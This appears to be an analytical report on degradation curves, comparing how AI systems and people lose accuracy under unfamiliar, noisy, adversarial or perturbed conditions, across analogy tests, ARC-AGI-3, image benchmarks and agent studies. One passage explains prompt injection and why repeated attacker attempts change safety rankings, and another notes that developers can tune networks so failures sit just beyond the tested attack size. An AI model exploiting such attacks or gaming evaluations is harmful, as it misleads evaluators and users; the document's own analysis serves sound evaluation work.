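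Changing a convention can make a task unfamiliar without making it more complicated. For example, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had language models do arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 4 is written 10. A model's accuracy should drop if it relies on habits from base 10 rather than a general method for adding. Models of the time beat random guessing on most such altered tasks, but the paper concluded that they relied partly on habits that don't transfer. Comparing a normal task with one altered version measures a single drop in performance, so it can't show how fast performance declines as tasks become less familiar.

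Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people as well as models and included intermediate levels of unfamiliarity. In one of their puzzles, *abcd* becomes *abce*, and the solver must say what *ijkl* should become. Most people answer *ijkm*. They also invented alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, and others made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, the 263 human participants were about equally accurate with every alphabet, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell, most of all with symbols.

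The same experiment has a second scale of severity, on which people come off worse. Some puzzles differ from their example in extra ways, such as running backwards or doubling every letter. These are the averages over all the alphabets:

| Extra differences | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 45% |
| 1 | 36% | 27% |
| 2 | 32% | 22% |
| 3 | 26% | 20% |

From the top row to the bottom, people lose about 2.2 logits and GPT-4 about 1.2. So people's performance declined less as the alphabet became stranger, and GPT-4's declined less as the puzzle became more complex, though GPT-4 started much lower. The rows aren't perfectly matched, because the last two leave out the symbol alphabets.

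Lewis and Mitchell also found a reversal in number puzzles, where the solver fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid. The missing cell is normally at the bottom right. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 went from 9 points ahead to 29 behind, and no rescaling can remove that reversal. But this is a single drop, and it is hard to place on a scale of severity because people found the altered puzzles no harder. If severity were measured by how much human accuracy fell, GPT-4's curve would drop vertically at zero.

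### Could the models just not count?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered another explanation for the models' decline: solving a puzzle in a scrambled alphabet requires working out each letter's position in the list, and language models were bad at counting. They let GPT-4 write and run its own code, which it mostly used to look up positions. It did about as well as people when it could use code, and significantly worse when it couldn't. It got nine out of ten wrong on one type of puzzle, where it had not used code to check how far apart the letters were.

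Lewis and Mitchell disagreed that solving their puzzles requires counting. Solvers only need to know which letter comes before or after another, and GPT-4 could nearly always identify it in the altered alphabets. Firestone's distinction between performance and competence applies here too, because using code may have either removed an unfair obstacle or replaced the reasoning the test was meant to measure.

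Some evidence on this comes from Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* They gave similar puzzles to adults, to children aged seven to nine, and to four models, first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek one and then in a list of symbols:

| Group or model | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
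| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Claude could name the neighbours of a letter or symbol about equally well in all three lists, but its puzzle scores still fell, so not knowing the order can't be the whole reason for its decline. Llama did badly with the symbols both when naming neighbours and when solving puzzles, which fits a simpler explanation, that it had trouble with the list itself.

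GPT-4o scores 23 points above the children with the Latin alphabet and 19 points below them with the symbols. It loses about 1.2 logits from Latin to Greek and 0.6 from Greek to symbols, while Llama loses 0.3 and then 2.0. Nobody knows whether the two changes of alphabet are equally large, so these losses don't give a rate of decline. GPT-4o is level with the children by the Greek alphabet, and Llama falls behind them only with the symbols.

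The comparison isn't quite even. The same five puzzle types appeared with each alphabet, so people may have improved with practice, although the models could also see their earlier answers. The models read the Greek letters as words, such as "alpha", and had to answer in at most ten tokens, which left no room to work out the answer first, as today's models usually do.

### What newer models do with a scrambled alphabet

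Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models the scrambled alphabet that Webb and colleagues had used. They used 600 puzzles with steps of one letter and 600 with steps of two. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy on the worst of the six puzzle types at a step of two.

| Model | Step of one | Step of two | Points lost | Logits lost | Worst type |
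|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% | 1.8 | 1.18 | 93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% | 5.2 | 0.49 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% | 4.7 | 0.28 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% | 1.7 | 0.07 | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% | 29.2 | 1.22 | 7% |

In logits, GPT-5.4 declined almost as much as GLM-5.3 because its errors rose from 5 to 16. With so few errors, the decline could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.2 logits, so percentage points are more useful here. Even if GPT-5.4 were perfect with the ordinary alphabet, scrambling the alphabet could have lowered its accuracy by no more than 0.8 percentage points at a step of one.

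This test measures only the drop in scores between two step sizes, both with the scrambled alphabet. It doesn't include the normal alphabet, so it doesn't show how much unfamiliarity lowers the weaker models' scores. Long and colleagues also didn't test people. They take a human score of 51.5% for a step of two from the earlier work, and four of the five models beat it. Unless that figure is far too low, people no longer outperform the best models on altered alphabets, and GPT-5.4 is no longer the newest model.

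Qwen has the smallest drop on either measure and averages 62.7%, but it gets only 3% of the puzzles right when it has to repair a faulty sequence. The average is a reasonable guide when all six types come up equally often, but the last column is more relevant when an opponent chooses the type.

Someone setting a medical exam could expose memorised answers by replacing the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the other answers". A candidate who merely recognises the old answer would get the new version wrong. But the new version is also harder for a candidate who reasons well, because they have to rule out every other option instead of finding the right one. Measuring how much of the drop in scores comes from this added difficulty requires testing people on both versions. Two versions would show only a single drop, so measuring how fast performance declines would require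 several degrees of rewording.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles designed to be new to whoever takes them. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim.

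The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reported that the best frontier model scored 0.5% in March. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning from move to move, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the latest scores:

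| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored higher when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. Part of what looked like an inability to handle new games was therefore a memory problem. Which setup is fairer depends on the question, but buyers will use the model with its memory switched on, and people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

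### What the human panel can and can't show

The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level, so the statement does not imply that a typical person would finish them all. The ARC-AGI-2 panel of more than 400 untrained people also served to check that the tasks could be solved.

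Nor is a score on ARC-AGI-3 a success rate. For each level that an agent completes,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15.

The levels get harder as the game goes on, so they form a natural scale of severity, but the total score doesn't show how performance changes along it. An agent that plays the first three of five levels exactly as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. An agent that finishes all five but takes 1.58 times as many actions on each also scores 40%, even though its performance stays constant relative to the baseline while the first agent's collapses after level three. *ARC-AGI-3* argues for scoring level by level to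 show where an agent is weak, and publishing those scores would also show how its performance changes as the levels get harder.

The human side of that curve would still look flatter than it should. Each level's baseline comes from an upper-middle performer among the people who completed it, so if only the better players reach the last level, they set the standard there. The designers also looked for levels where many people got stuck, treated them as possible signs of unclear rules, and revised games that too few people could finish. These revisions make sense for a test that people should be able to pass, but they remove many of the places where human performance would have dropped sharply. We therefore can't tell from these games whether human performance declines gradually in unfamiliar situations generally.

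### When the unfamiliar becomes familiar

Distance from the training data is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, and that distance shrinks once a test is public. While testing Gemini 3 on the earlier puzzles, the foundation noticed that the model matched numbers to colours correctly although nobody had told it the code. The puzzles were evidently well represented in its training. A later score on the same benchmark may therefore reflect less severe conditions for the model than an earlier one, even though the questions are just as hard for people.

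Preparation can also raise a system's score greatly on one game without helping on another. Researchers built a set of aids while looking at three of the public games. With these aids, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a different one it scored 0% with or without them. For this reason, the official leaderboard excludes systems prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3.

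A smaller model can still learn new games when its software suits the task. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system that used an open model, had no internet access, and scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. The system did not train on the test games and had to learn each game's rules by keeping notes. This is weaker evidence about how the model would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

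On some visual tasks, people were still far ahead of AI models in the middle of 2026. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 questions that involve, for example, counting connected shapes. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. The test has only one level of difficulty, so it measures the gap between people and models but not how fast or how much either group's performance declines as conditions worsen. It also predates GPT-6, and models' rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 is a good reason not to assume that the gap is still so wide.

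### The worst alteration within reach

With a hostile input, somebody has searched for the failure. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed a degradation curve for this case. Its severity is the size ε of the largest alteration that the attacker may make. They define two versions:

robustness curve: r(ε) = share of inputs for which some alteration of size ε or less leads to a wrong answer

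margin curve: m(ε) = share of inputs for which some alteration of size ε or less changes the answer

Both curves rise as the attacker gets more freedom, and 1 − r(ε) is the accuracy that remains. At ε = 0, the robustness curve equals the ordinary error rate, because it includes inputs that the system already gets wrong. The margin curve starts at zero. For a program that labels every picture "cat", it stays at zero, since no change to a picture changes the label. The margin curve therefore has the same flaw as the measures of decline under which a coin flip is perfectly robust. The robustness curve includes the program's errors even at ε = 0.

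The size of an attack also needs a definition. Two common measures are the largest change to any single colour value and the straight-line distance between the old and new pictures, treated as long lists of numbers. For the simplest classifiers, which separate categories by a flat boundary, switching between such measures only stretches or squeezes the axis. With curved boundaries, it can change the curve's shape, so whether a classifier fails abruptly can depend on the measure. Göpfert and colleagues construct an example in which the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size under one measure and climbs in several steps under the others.

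### The best defence depends on the size of the attack

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared small image networks trained in different ways. They tested the networks on pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories. The table shows the networks' accuracy under attack, converted from their error rates. An attack of size 4/255 can change each colour value by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

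| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin method with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Universal margin method | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on pictures altered to fool it, ranks first at the smallest size of alteration, third at the middle size and fourth at the largest. At the largest size, it is one point behind a method that it beat by 16 points at a smaller size. Straight lines on a logit scale suggest that it and the robust-loss network perform equally well at a size of about 2/255. Researchers commonly use sizes in the range that includes all three, so the inventor of each defence could legitimately choose one that favours it.

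Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 publications on adversarial robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one perturbation size, so readers could not see whether the ranking of classifiers changed with size. They also proved that testing a few more sizes does not guarantee a reliable ranking. For any two separate sets of sizes, one can construct data and a pair of classifiers so that one classifier wins at every size in the first set and the other wins at every size in the second.

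Developers can also train a network to do well at the one perturbation size used in testing. On two simple data sets, the curves of networks trained against perturbations of a particular size bent near that size. Risse and colleagues read this as a possible sign that training had moved the failures just past the point where anyone would test. Reporting a full curve doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers see the bend.

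The networks are tiny and old, so the numbers aren't evidence about current vision models, but the argument doesn't depend on those numbers. The networks here change rank often enough as the perturbation grows that a robustness ranking is close to meaningless unless it states the perturbation size.

### Why a weak attack flatters the system

Finding the exact smallest harmful alteration usually takes too much computation for a large network. Researchers instead run an attack, a program that searches for harmful alterations, and count how often it succeeds. A successful attack proves that the input is vulnerable, but a failed one is inconclusive because a better search might have worked.

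If an attack of size 4/255 fools a network on 30% of pictures, then at least 30% are vulnerable, and the remaining accuracy of 70% is an upper bound on the network's true robustness. Göpfert and colleagues note that even a system that withstands every current attack may fail against one that somebody invents later. For noise or blur, testing on more pictures brings the estimate closer to the truth, but with a weak attack it makes the estimate more precise while leaving it too high.

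A crossover between two measured curves can be false if the attack suits one system better than the other. Some defences provide a certified radius, a size within which no alteration can change the answer, and this gives a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size. Suppose a proof guarantees one network at least 40% accuracy at a given size, while an attack of that size has already reduced another network to 35%. The first network is then more robust at that size, whatever attacks are developed later. Establishing a reversal would require a second size at which the second network's guaranteed accuracy is higher than the first network's accuracy under attack.

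### Do the same alterations mislead people?

The definition assumes that the correct label stays the same. If an alteration is so large that people now see a dog, a network that answers "dog" hasn't made a mistake. The severity axis should therefore end where people begin to see something different, but a single number for the size of an alteration is a poor measure of what people perceive. People may notice a change in a clear sky and miss an equally large one in foliage. Göpfert and colleagues accept the usual size measures as a starting point because alterations that score low on them are often invisible to people.

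Altered images can mislead people too, as did the cat that looked like a dog at a brief glance. Researchers had computed that alteration to fool networks, however. An attacker can use a network's internal workings to find the most harmful change, but nobody can do that with a viewer's brain. Alterations borrowed from networks are therefore a weak attack on people and give only an upper bound on human robustness. A gap between human accuracy under these alterations and a machine's accuracy under direct attack isn't fair evidence of a human advantage.

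A more even test would compute the alterations on a third system and show the same altered images to both the AI and people. It would measure how each copes with the same difficult images rather than the worst case for either, so a crossover between their performance curves would be meaningful.

### Counting attempts instead of measuring size

There is no obvious way to measure the size of an attack on a language model. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and a short text may do more harm than a long one. The number of attempts is a more practical measure of severity, and it's easy to interpret, since an attacker who can try a thousand times a day is a greater threat than one who can try once.

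Suppose attempts to mislead system A always work in 2% of situations and never work in the rest. Against system B, each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of working in any situation. The chance that at least one of k attempts against B works is 1 − 0.995^k.

| Attempts | Successful attacks on A | Successful attacks on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 2% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 2% | 39% |

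On a single attempt, B looks four times as safe as A. By the fifth attempt A is safer, and after a hundred the difference is very large. If a developer publishes only the first row, readers can't see this reversal. Multiplying A's single-attempt rate by the number of attempts would also give a badly wrong estimate. As with repeated runs of an agent, the two systems can be told apart only by repeating attempts in the same situation.

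Real attackers learn from failures and may keep returning to a weak spot they find in A, so their attempts aren't independent. A measured rate also depends on the testers' skill and where they hid the text, so it is again a lower bound on the danger. For a company choosing an email assistant, the useful figure is how often testers at least as capable as a likely outside attacker succeed within the number of tries that attacker could realistically make before someone notices.

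## Does a high clean score already imply a slow decline?

If clean scores predicted which systems cope best with worse conditions, measuring whole curves would be unnecessary. For image classifiers, they often do. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 models through 213 tests. Some tests used new, unaltered photographs, including ImageNetV2, which repeats the procedure that produced ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. The models did worse on the new photographs, but their ImageNet accuracy predicted their accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly.

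### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the finding to more than 3,000 trained models and several other tasks. They plotted each model's accuracy under familiar conditions against its accuracy under changed ones, after stretching both scales with the probit, a conversion very similar to the logit. In many cases the models fell along a straight line. The table shows how much of the variation the line explains (R²):

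| Familiar test | Changed conditions | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The same collection procedure, repeated | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite pictures | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise in every pixel | 0.44 |

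Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line but not off it.

The bottom row matters most for degradation curves, because random noise is a common way to degrade pictures. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93. The line did not fit the results for slides of breast tissue at all. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored between 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital, where staff stained and scanned the tissue differently.

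If most models lie on a line, a model is unusually robust only when it lies above it. Taori and colleagues call the distance from the line *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = accuracy in changed conditions − accuracy the line predicts from the clean score

Suppose the line predicts that every model loses 0.7 logits. A model that falls from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +8.5 points, because the line predicts 66.5%. A model that falls from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −5.7 points, because the line predicts 81.7%, although it is still more accurate than the first model.

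A model can also rise above the line by getting worse at everything, so Taori and colleagues add a second measure, *relative robustness*. (Other researchers use this name for one minus relative loss.)

relative robustness = accuracy in changed conditions with the robustness method − accuracy in the same conditions without it

Adversarial training shows why both are needed. On a test that uses the worst frame from a short stretch of video, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Most methods designed to make networks robust gave no effective robustness on new photographs. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and the best of those gained only one or two points on ImageNetV2.

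### A straight line says little about slopes

A model's position on the line predicts its accuracy in changed conditions, which is different from predicting how much it declines. Suppose the line has the form

logit(changed) = a + b × logit(clean)

Then the loss is

logits lost = −a + (1 − b) × logit(clean)

Here b compares models with each other and is not the slope of any one model's degradation curve. If b is 1, every model loses the same number of logits. If b is below 1, models with higher clean scores lose more, and if b is above 1, they lose less. Each of the three lines in the table takes a model from 80% to 66.5%, a loss of 0.70 logits. The table also shows how each line affects a stronger model that starts at 95%.

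| b | Stronger model ends at | Logits it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 85.5% | 1.17 |
| 1.0 | 90.4% | 0.70 |
| 1.3 | 93.8% | 0.23 |

The correlation is perfect in all three cases, and the stronger model stays ahead. A high correlation is therefore good evidence against crossovers among the models on the line, but it doesn't show that a high clean score goes with a slow decline.

Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model in which such lines arise. Two categories of pictures form two bell-shaped clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The change in conditions multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. Then

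probit(changed accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × probit(clean accuracy)

The random push has little effect because, in a very high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary. So α / γ corresponds to b. If conditions bring the categories closer together or make each more varied, b is below 1 and stronger classifiers lose more on this scale.

In the same model, the line can fail in two ways. An attacker who knows the classifiers can choose a harmful direction for the push. Extra training data can also contain information about the coming change, which lifts a model above the line. Both are common in practice, which is a reason not to apply the line to hostile inputs or use it to compare models with very different training.

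### Stronger models usually know what weaker ones know

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, attribute these trends to overlap in which pictures models get right. In every pair of the 66 ImageNet models they compared, the pictures that only the weaker model got right made up less than 9% of the total, and in about three-quarters of pairs they made up less than 5%. They prove that if the stronger model gets right every picture that the weaker one does, and the change in conditions is modest, the accuracies must lie close to a line.

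The overlap also shows when the order of two models can reverse. Suppose model A is 78% accurate and model B is 76% accurate, and that only A is right on 6% of pictures and only B on 4%. B overtakes A if the mix of pictures changes so that those only B gets right become more than 1.5 times as common relative to those only A gets right. Suppose model C is 60% accurate, and that only C is right on 2% of pictures and only A on 20%. For C to overtake A, the equivalent change would have to be more than tenfold. Models with close scores can therefore switch order under changes too mild to reverse a large gap.

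When models make mistakes independently, even a wide gap in accuracy is a less reliable guide to how they will rank after the data changes. Mania and Sra construct three such models, which are 60%, 70% and 80% accurate. After a change that is, by their measure, no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the accuracies are 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle model falls below the one that was weakest.

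People and machines are closer to this second case, since earlier comparisons found that people share more of their mistakes with each other than with networks. People also don't fall on the models' line. Taori and colleagues report that people classify pictures from the original ImageNet and ImageNetV2 about equally well, while Mania and Sra cite drops of 11 to 14 percentage points for models. A machine that scored five points higher than people on the original set could easily score lower than them on ImageNetV2. The line is therefore a reason not to measure slopes when comparing similar machines, but not when comparing a machine with a person.

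### Tests that leave out the danger

A network may rely on a clue that happens to accompany the right answer. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in chest images. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A model that relies on the tube does well on such images but can miss patients without one, who most need a diagnosis.

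If the misleading clue is just as helpful in the changed test, relying on it doesn't lower a model's score, and the models with the best clean scores still do best. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks have this fault. They derive the conditions under which a change exposes a model's reliance on such clues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the data sets they examined still showed the line, so they consider those data sets unsuitable for testing this kind of robustness.

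This weakens the case for clean scores but doesn't refute it. A test that shows the line may still represent the changes a particular user will face. For example, clean scores predicted performance well on satellite pictures from later years, which are a real change. The criticism applies when a user expects a helpful clue to disappear, as it would in a clinic that scans patients before treatment.

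An average can also hide groups of examples within a single test on which the stronger model does worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard tests for groups on which models with higher clean scores did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test's examples. Suppose two models score 80% and 90% on clean data. On half of the changed examples they score 70% and 60%, and on the other half 50% and 80%. The second model has the higher average, 70% against 60%, but trails by ten points on half of the examples. Any search of this kind will find some groups by chance, but a group is less likely to be due to chance if it makes up half the test and its examples have something in common.

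Better performance on familiar data sometimes goes with worse performance on changed data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases of this for the tissue slides and for four of five other data sets.

A slow decline on artificially damaged images can also be a poor guide to robustness on new photographs. Taori and colleagues tested whether models that resist artificial damage also have effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation was 0.24 for a range of image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Some single corruptions, such as blur and brightness, were better predictors than the average across all corruptions, but training networks on blur or brightness gave them little robustness to new photographs.

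### Do AI agents keep their ranks?

An agent's score depends on its model and its scaffold, the software that runs the model's tools and memory. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) studied whether a fraction of a benchmark's tasks can reproduce the full benchmark's results. The data cover eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga chose tasks using some agents' results, then used those tasks to rank and score other agents, including some with unfamiliar scaffolds.

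Rankings stayed much more accurate than predicted scores. With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was between 0.90 and 0.96, and averaged over all methods it was between 0.85 and 0.91. The R² for predicted scores fell from 0.90 in the easiest setting to 0.65 for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, and to 0.54 when a random fifth of the agents was held out.

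These correlations compare agents' scores on part of a test with their scores on the whole test, in the same set-up. The chosen tasks also count towards the full score, which raises the correlation. The study didn't test whether agents kept their ranks when given a new scaffold, broken tools or reworded instructions. The result supports saving money on leaderboards, but provides little evidence about crossovers as conditions worsen.

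The hardest tasks alone reproduced the full ranking poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.64, because almost every agent failed them. Tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved reproduced it best. Where nearly everyone fails, the order is mostly luck, so an apparent crossover between degradation curves at extreme severity deserves little trust.

### Another look at the fallen leader

Xu and colleagues reported in *AgentPerturb* that disturbed information dropped DeepSeek-V4-Flash from first place to seventh on APEX-Agents. This is the clearest published reversal among current agents.

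The study's own count of failures casts doubt on that fall. The model's clean score of 88.0 means it solved 22 of the 25 tasks. Each task had 12 disturbed versions, so those 22 tasks had 264 between them. The model's disturbed score of 47.0 means about 141 successes in 300 runs, which leaves at least 123 failures on those 264 versions. Yet Xu and colleagues say they examined every case in which the model passed the clean task and failed a disturbed version, and they list only ten for APEX-Agents. For Toolathlon, their second benchmark, the same arithmetic gives 20 failures, which matches the number they list.

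Partial credit is an unlikely explanation. The APEX-Agents grader can award it, but eight of the ten clean scores correspond to a whole number of solved tasks. The count of ten and the score of 47.0 could also agree if most of the disturbed runs had gone unscored, but then the score would rest on fewer than 90 of the 300 runs. If the count is right and every run was scored, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have scored about 85 and stayed in first place.

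The remaining scores give mixed support for measuring slopes. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between clean and disturbed scores is 0.65 on APEX-Agents, or 0.88 without DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On Toolathlon it is 0.98, so choosing a model by its clean score would have worked almost as well there as choosing by its disturbed score.

The best evidence that slopes differ comes from Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max, which both started at 64.0 but ended 17.7 points apart. With 25 tasks, that gap is suggestive but not conclusive. If each model's success rate has a standard deviation of 40 points across tasks, each average has a standard error of 8 points. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of about 11 points if the two models' success rates are uncorrelated across tasks, and less if the models tend to do poorly on the same tasks.

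Xu and colleagues also compared relative loss with an outside index of general capability. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The rank correlations, calculated from their published figures, are about 0.30 and 0.36. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderately strong link is still possible.

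Relative loss hardly carried over from one benchmark to the other. The rank correlation between models' results on APEX-Agents and Toolathlon was 0.05 for relative loss, compared with 0.42 for clean scores. The difference between these correlations could be chance, but the result does not support the idea that a model has a general rate of decline. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes a stricter way to study this in language models. It compares performance on two changed tests after removing the part predicted by performance on the familiar test, because otherwise better models simply do better on both.

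The study has no severity scale, and one result shows that it would be hard to base one on the size of the change. Rewriting a tool's description lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a whole tool lowered it by only 5.3. A false description is harder to notice than a missing tool because it produces no error message. Success rates also don't reflect all of the damage. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when disturbed than when clean, because a few of the disturbed runs used far more.

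### Reliability is more than robustness

Rabanser and colleagues found that models had become much more accurate over two years but only slightly more reliable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks.

Much of the lag is unrelated to worse conditions. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency between repeated runs, predictability and robustness. Consistency was low in all 15 models, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. A model can be inconsistent even when every tool works and every instruction is clear. Robustness generally improved with model size, which fits the view that better models also decline less as conditions worsen.

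The robustness part has three measures, for failing tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions. Each is calculated as

robustness = accuracy in worse conditions / clean accuracy, with a maximum of 1

Most models scored close to 1 for failing tools and altered formats. Even an unaffected model will average slightly below 1, because unlucky results lower its score while the cap keeps lucky ones from raising it above 1.

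Near-perfect scores on tests with failing tools may only mean that the tests were too mild. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20%. If an agent can retry and the faults are independent, three attempts all fail only 0.8% of the time. At a fault rate of 60%, all three would fail 21.6% of the time, and agents with similar scores might start to differ. Testing several fault rates would show whether they do. *ReliabilityBench*, which Xu and colleagues describe, tests agents with reworded requests and with faults such as timeouts and outdated data, so it covers more of the problems an agent might meet at work.

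Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would be reliable, but point out that current models are far from it. Even a perfect clean score would not guarantee robustness, though, because a model that is consistent on the clean tasks could still fail when someone rewords them.

### How a strong correlation can coexist with reversals

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the range of models in each study. Suppose a hundred models lie around a line with b equal to 1, and a typical model is 0.2 logits above or below it. If the clean scores have a standard deviation of 1 logit, R² is 0.96. If a study includes only the leading models, whose clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 logits, R² drops to 0.36, even though the models scatter just as much around the line.

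The chance of a reversal also depends on how far apart the clean scores are. Assuming bell-shaped scatter, two models whose clean scores are 1 logit apart will swap places about once in 5,000 cases, while two that are 0.1 logits apart will swap in 36% of cases. Miller and colleagues included everything from simple classical methods to the best networks of the time, and such a wide range tends to raise the correlation. A buyer usually compares a few leading products, and the clean score is a much weaker guide to how those will rank in worse conditions.

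Small tests add false reversals to the real ones. For a model with a success rate of 80%, a 25-task test has a standard error of 0.5 logits, more than twice the scatter in the example. With 1,109 pictures, the size of one of the video tests that Taori and colleagues used, the standard error is less than 0.08. Agent studies usually use few tasks because each one is expensive to run, so models that lie exactly on the line can still appear to decline at very different rates.

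Luck also makes the top scorers on a clean test seem more fragile than they are. Suppose ten models each have a true success rate of 75% and take a test of 25 tasks, with independent luck. The luckiest will score about 88%. On a second test under the same conditions, it should score about 75%, an apparent decline of 13 points. A study that tests each clean task once and each disturbed task in 12 versions is especially prone to this error, because its clean scores are noisier than its disturbed ones. Repeating the clean tests as often as the disturbed ones would remove much of the problem.

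The type of change also matters, and a larger sample doesn't remove its effect. Clean scores predicted performance best when researchers collected new pictures in much the same way as the old ones. They predicted it poorly when hospitals prepared slides differently or when noise had a different structure from the pictures. With an attacker or the loss of a helpful clue, clean scores can stop predicting performance altogether. Among agents, the models differed more under reworded instructions than under the mild tool faults that Rabanser and colleagues chose.

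A buyer can sensibly use clean scores to rule out models that are far behind, then test the remaining few under the conditions of the job. If one of the candidates is a person, clean scores can't replace that test, because nobody has shown that the relationship between clean scores and scores under worse conditions is the same for people and machines.

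## Do crossover points predict deployment failures better than leaderboard ranks?

A crossover point can't by itself predict how often a system will fail in use, because it doesn't show how often conditions get that bad. The failure rate depends on exposure:

failure rate in use = sum, over all severities, of exposure × error rate at that severity

Suppose the invented machine and person of the first section meet only cases at severity 0 or 3. Per 100 cases, the machine makes 5 fewer errors than the person at severity 0 and 18 more at severity 3. The person therefore does better overall only if more than 5 / (5 + 18), or about 22%, of the cases are at severity 3. Here are four other workplaces where the two might compete:

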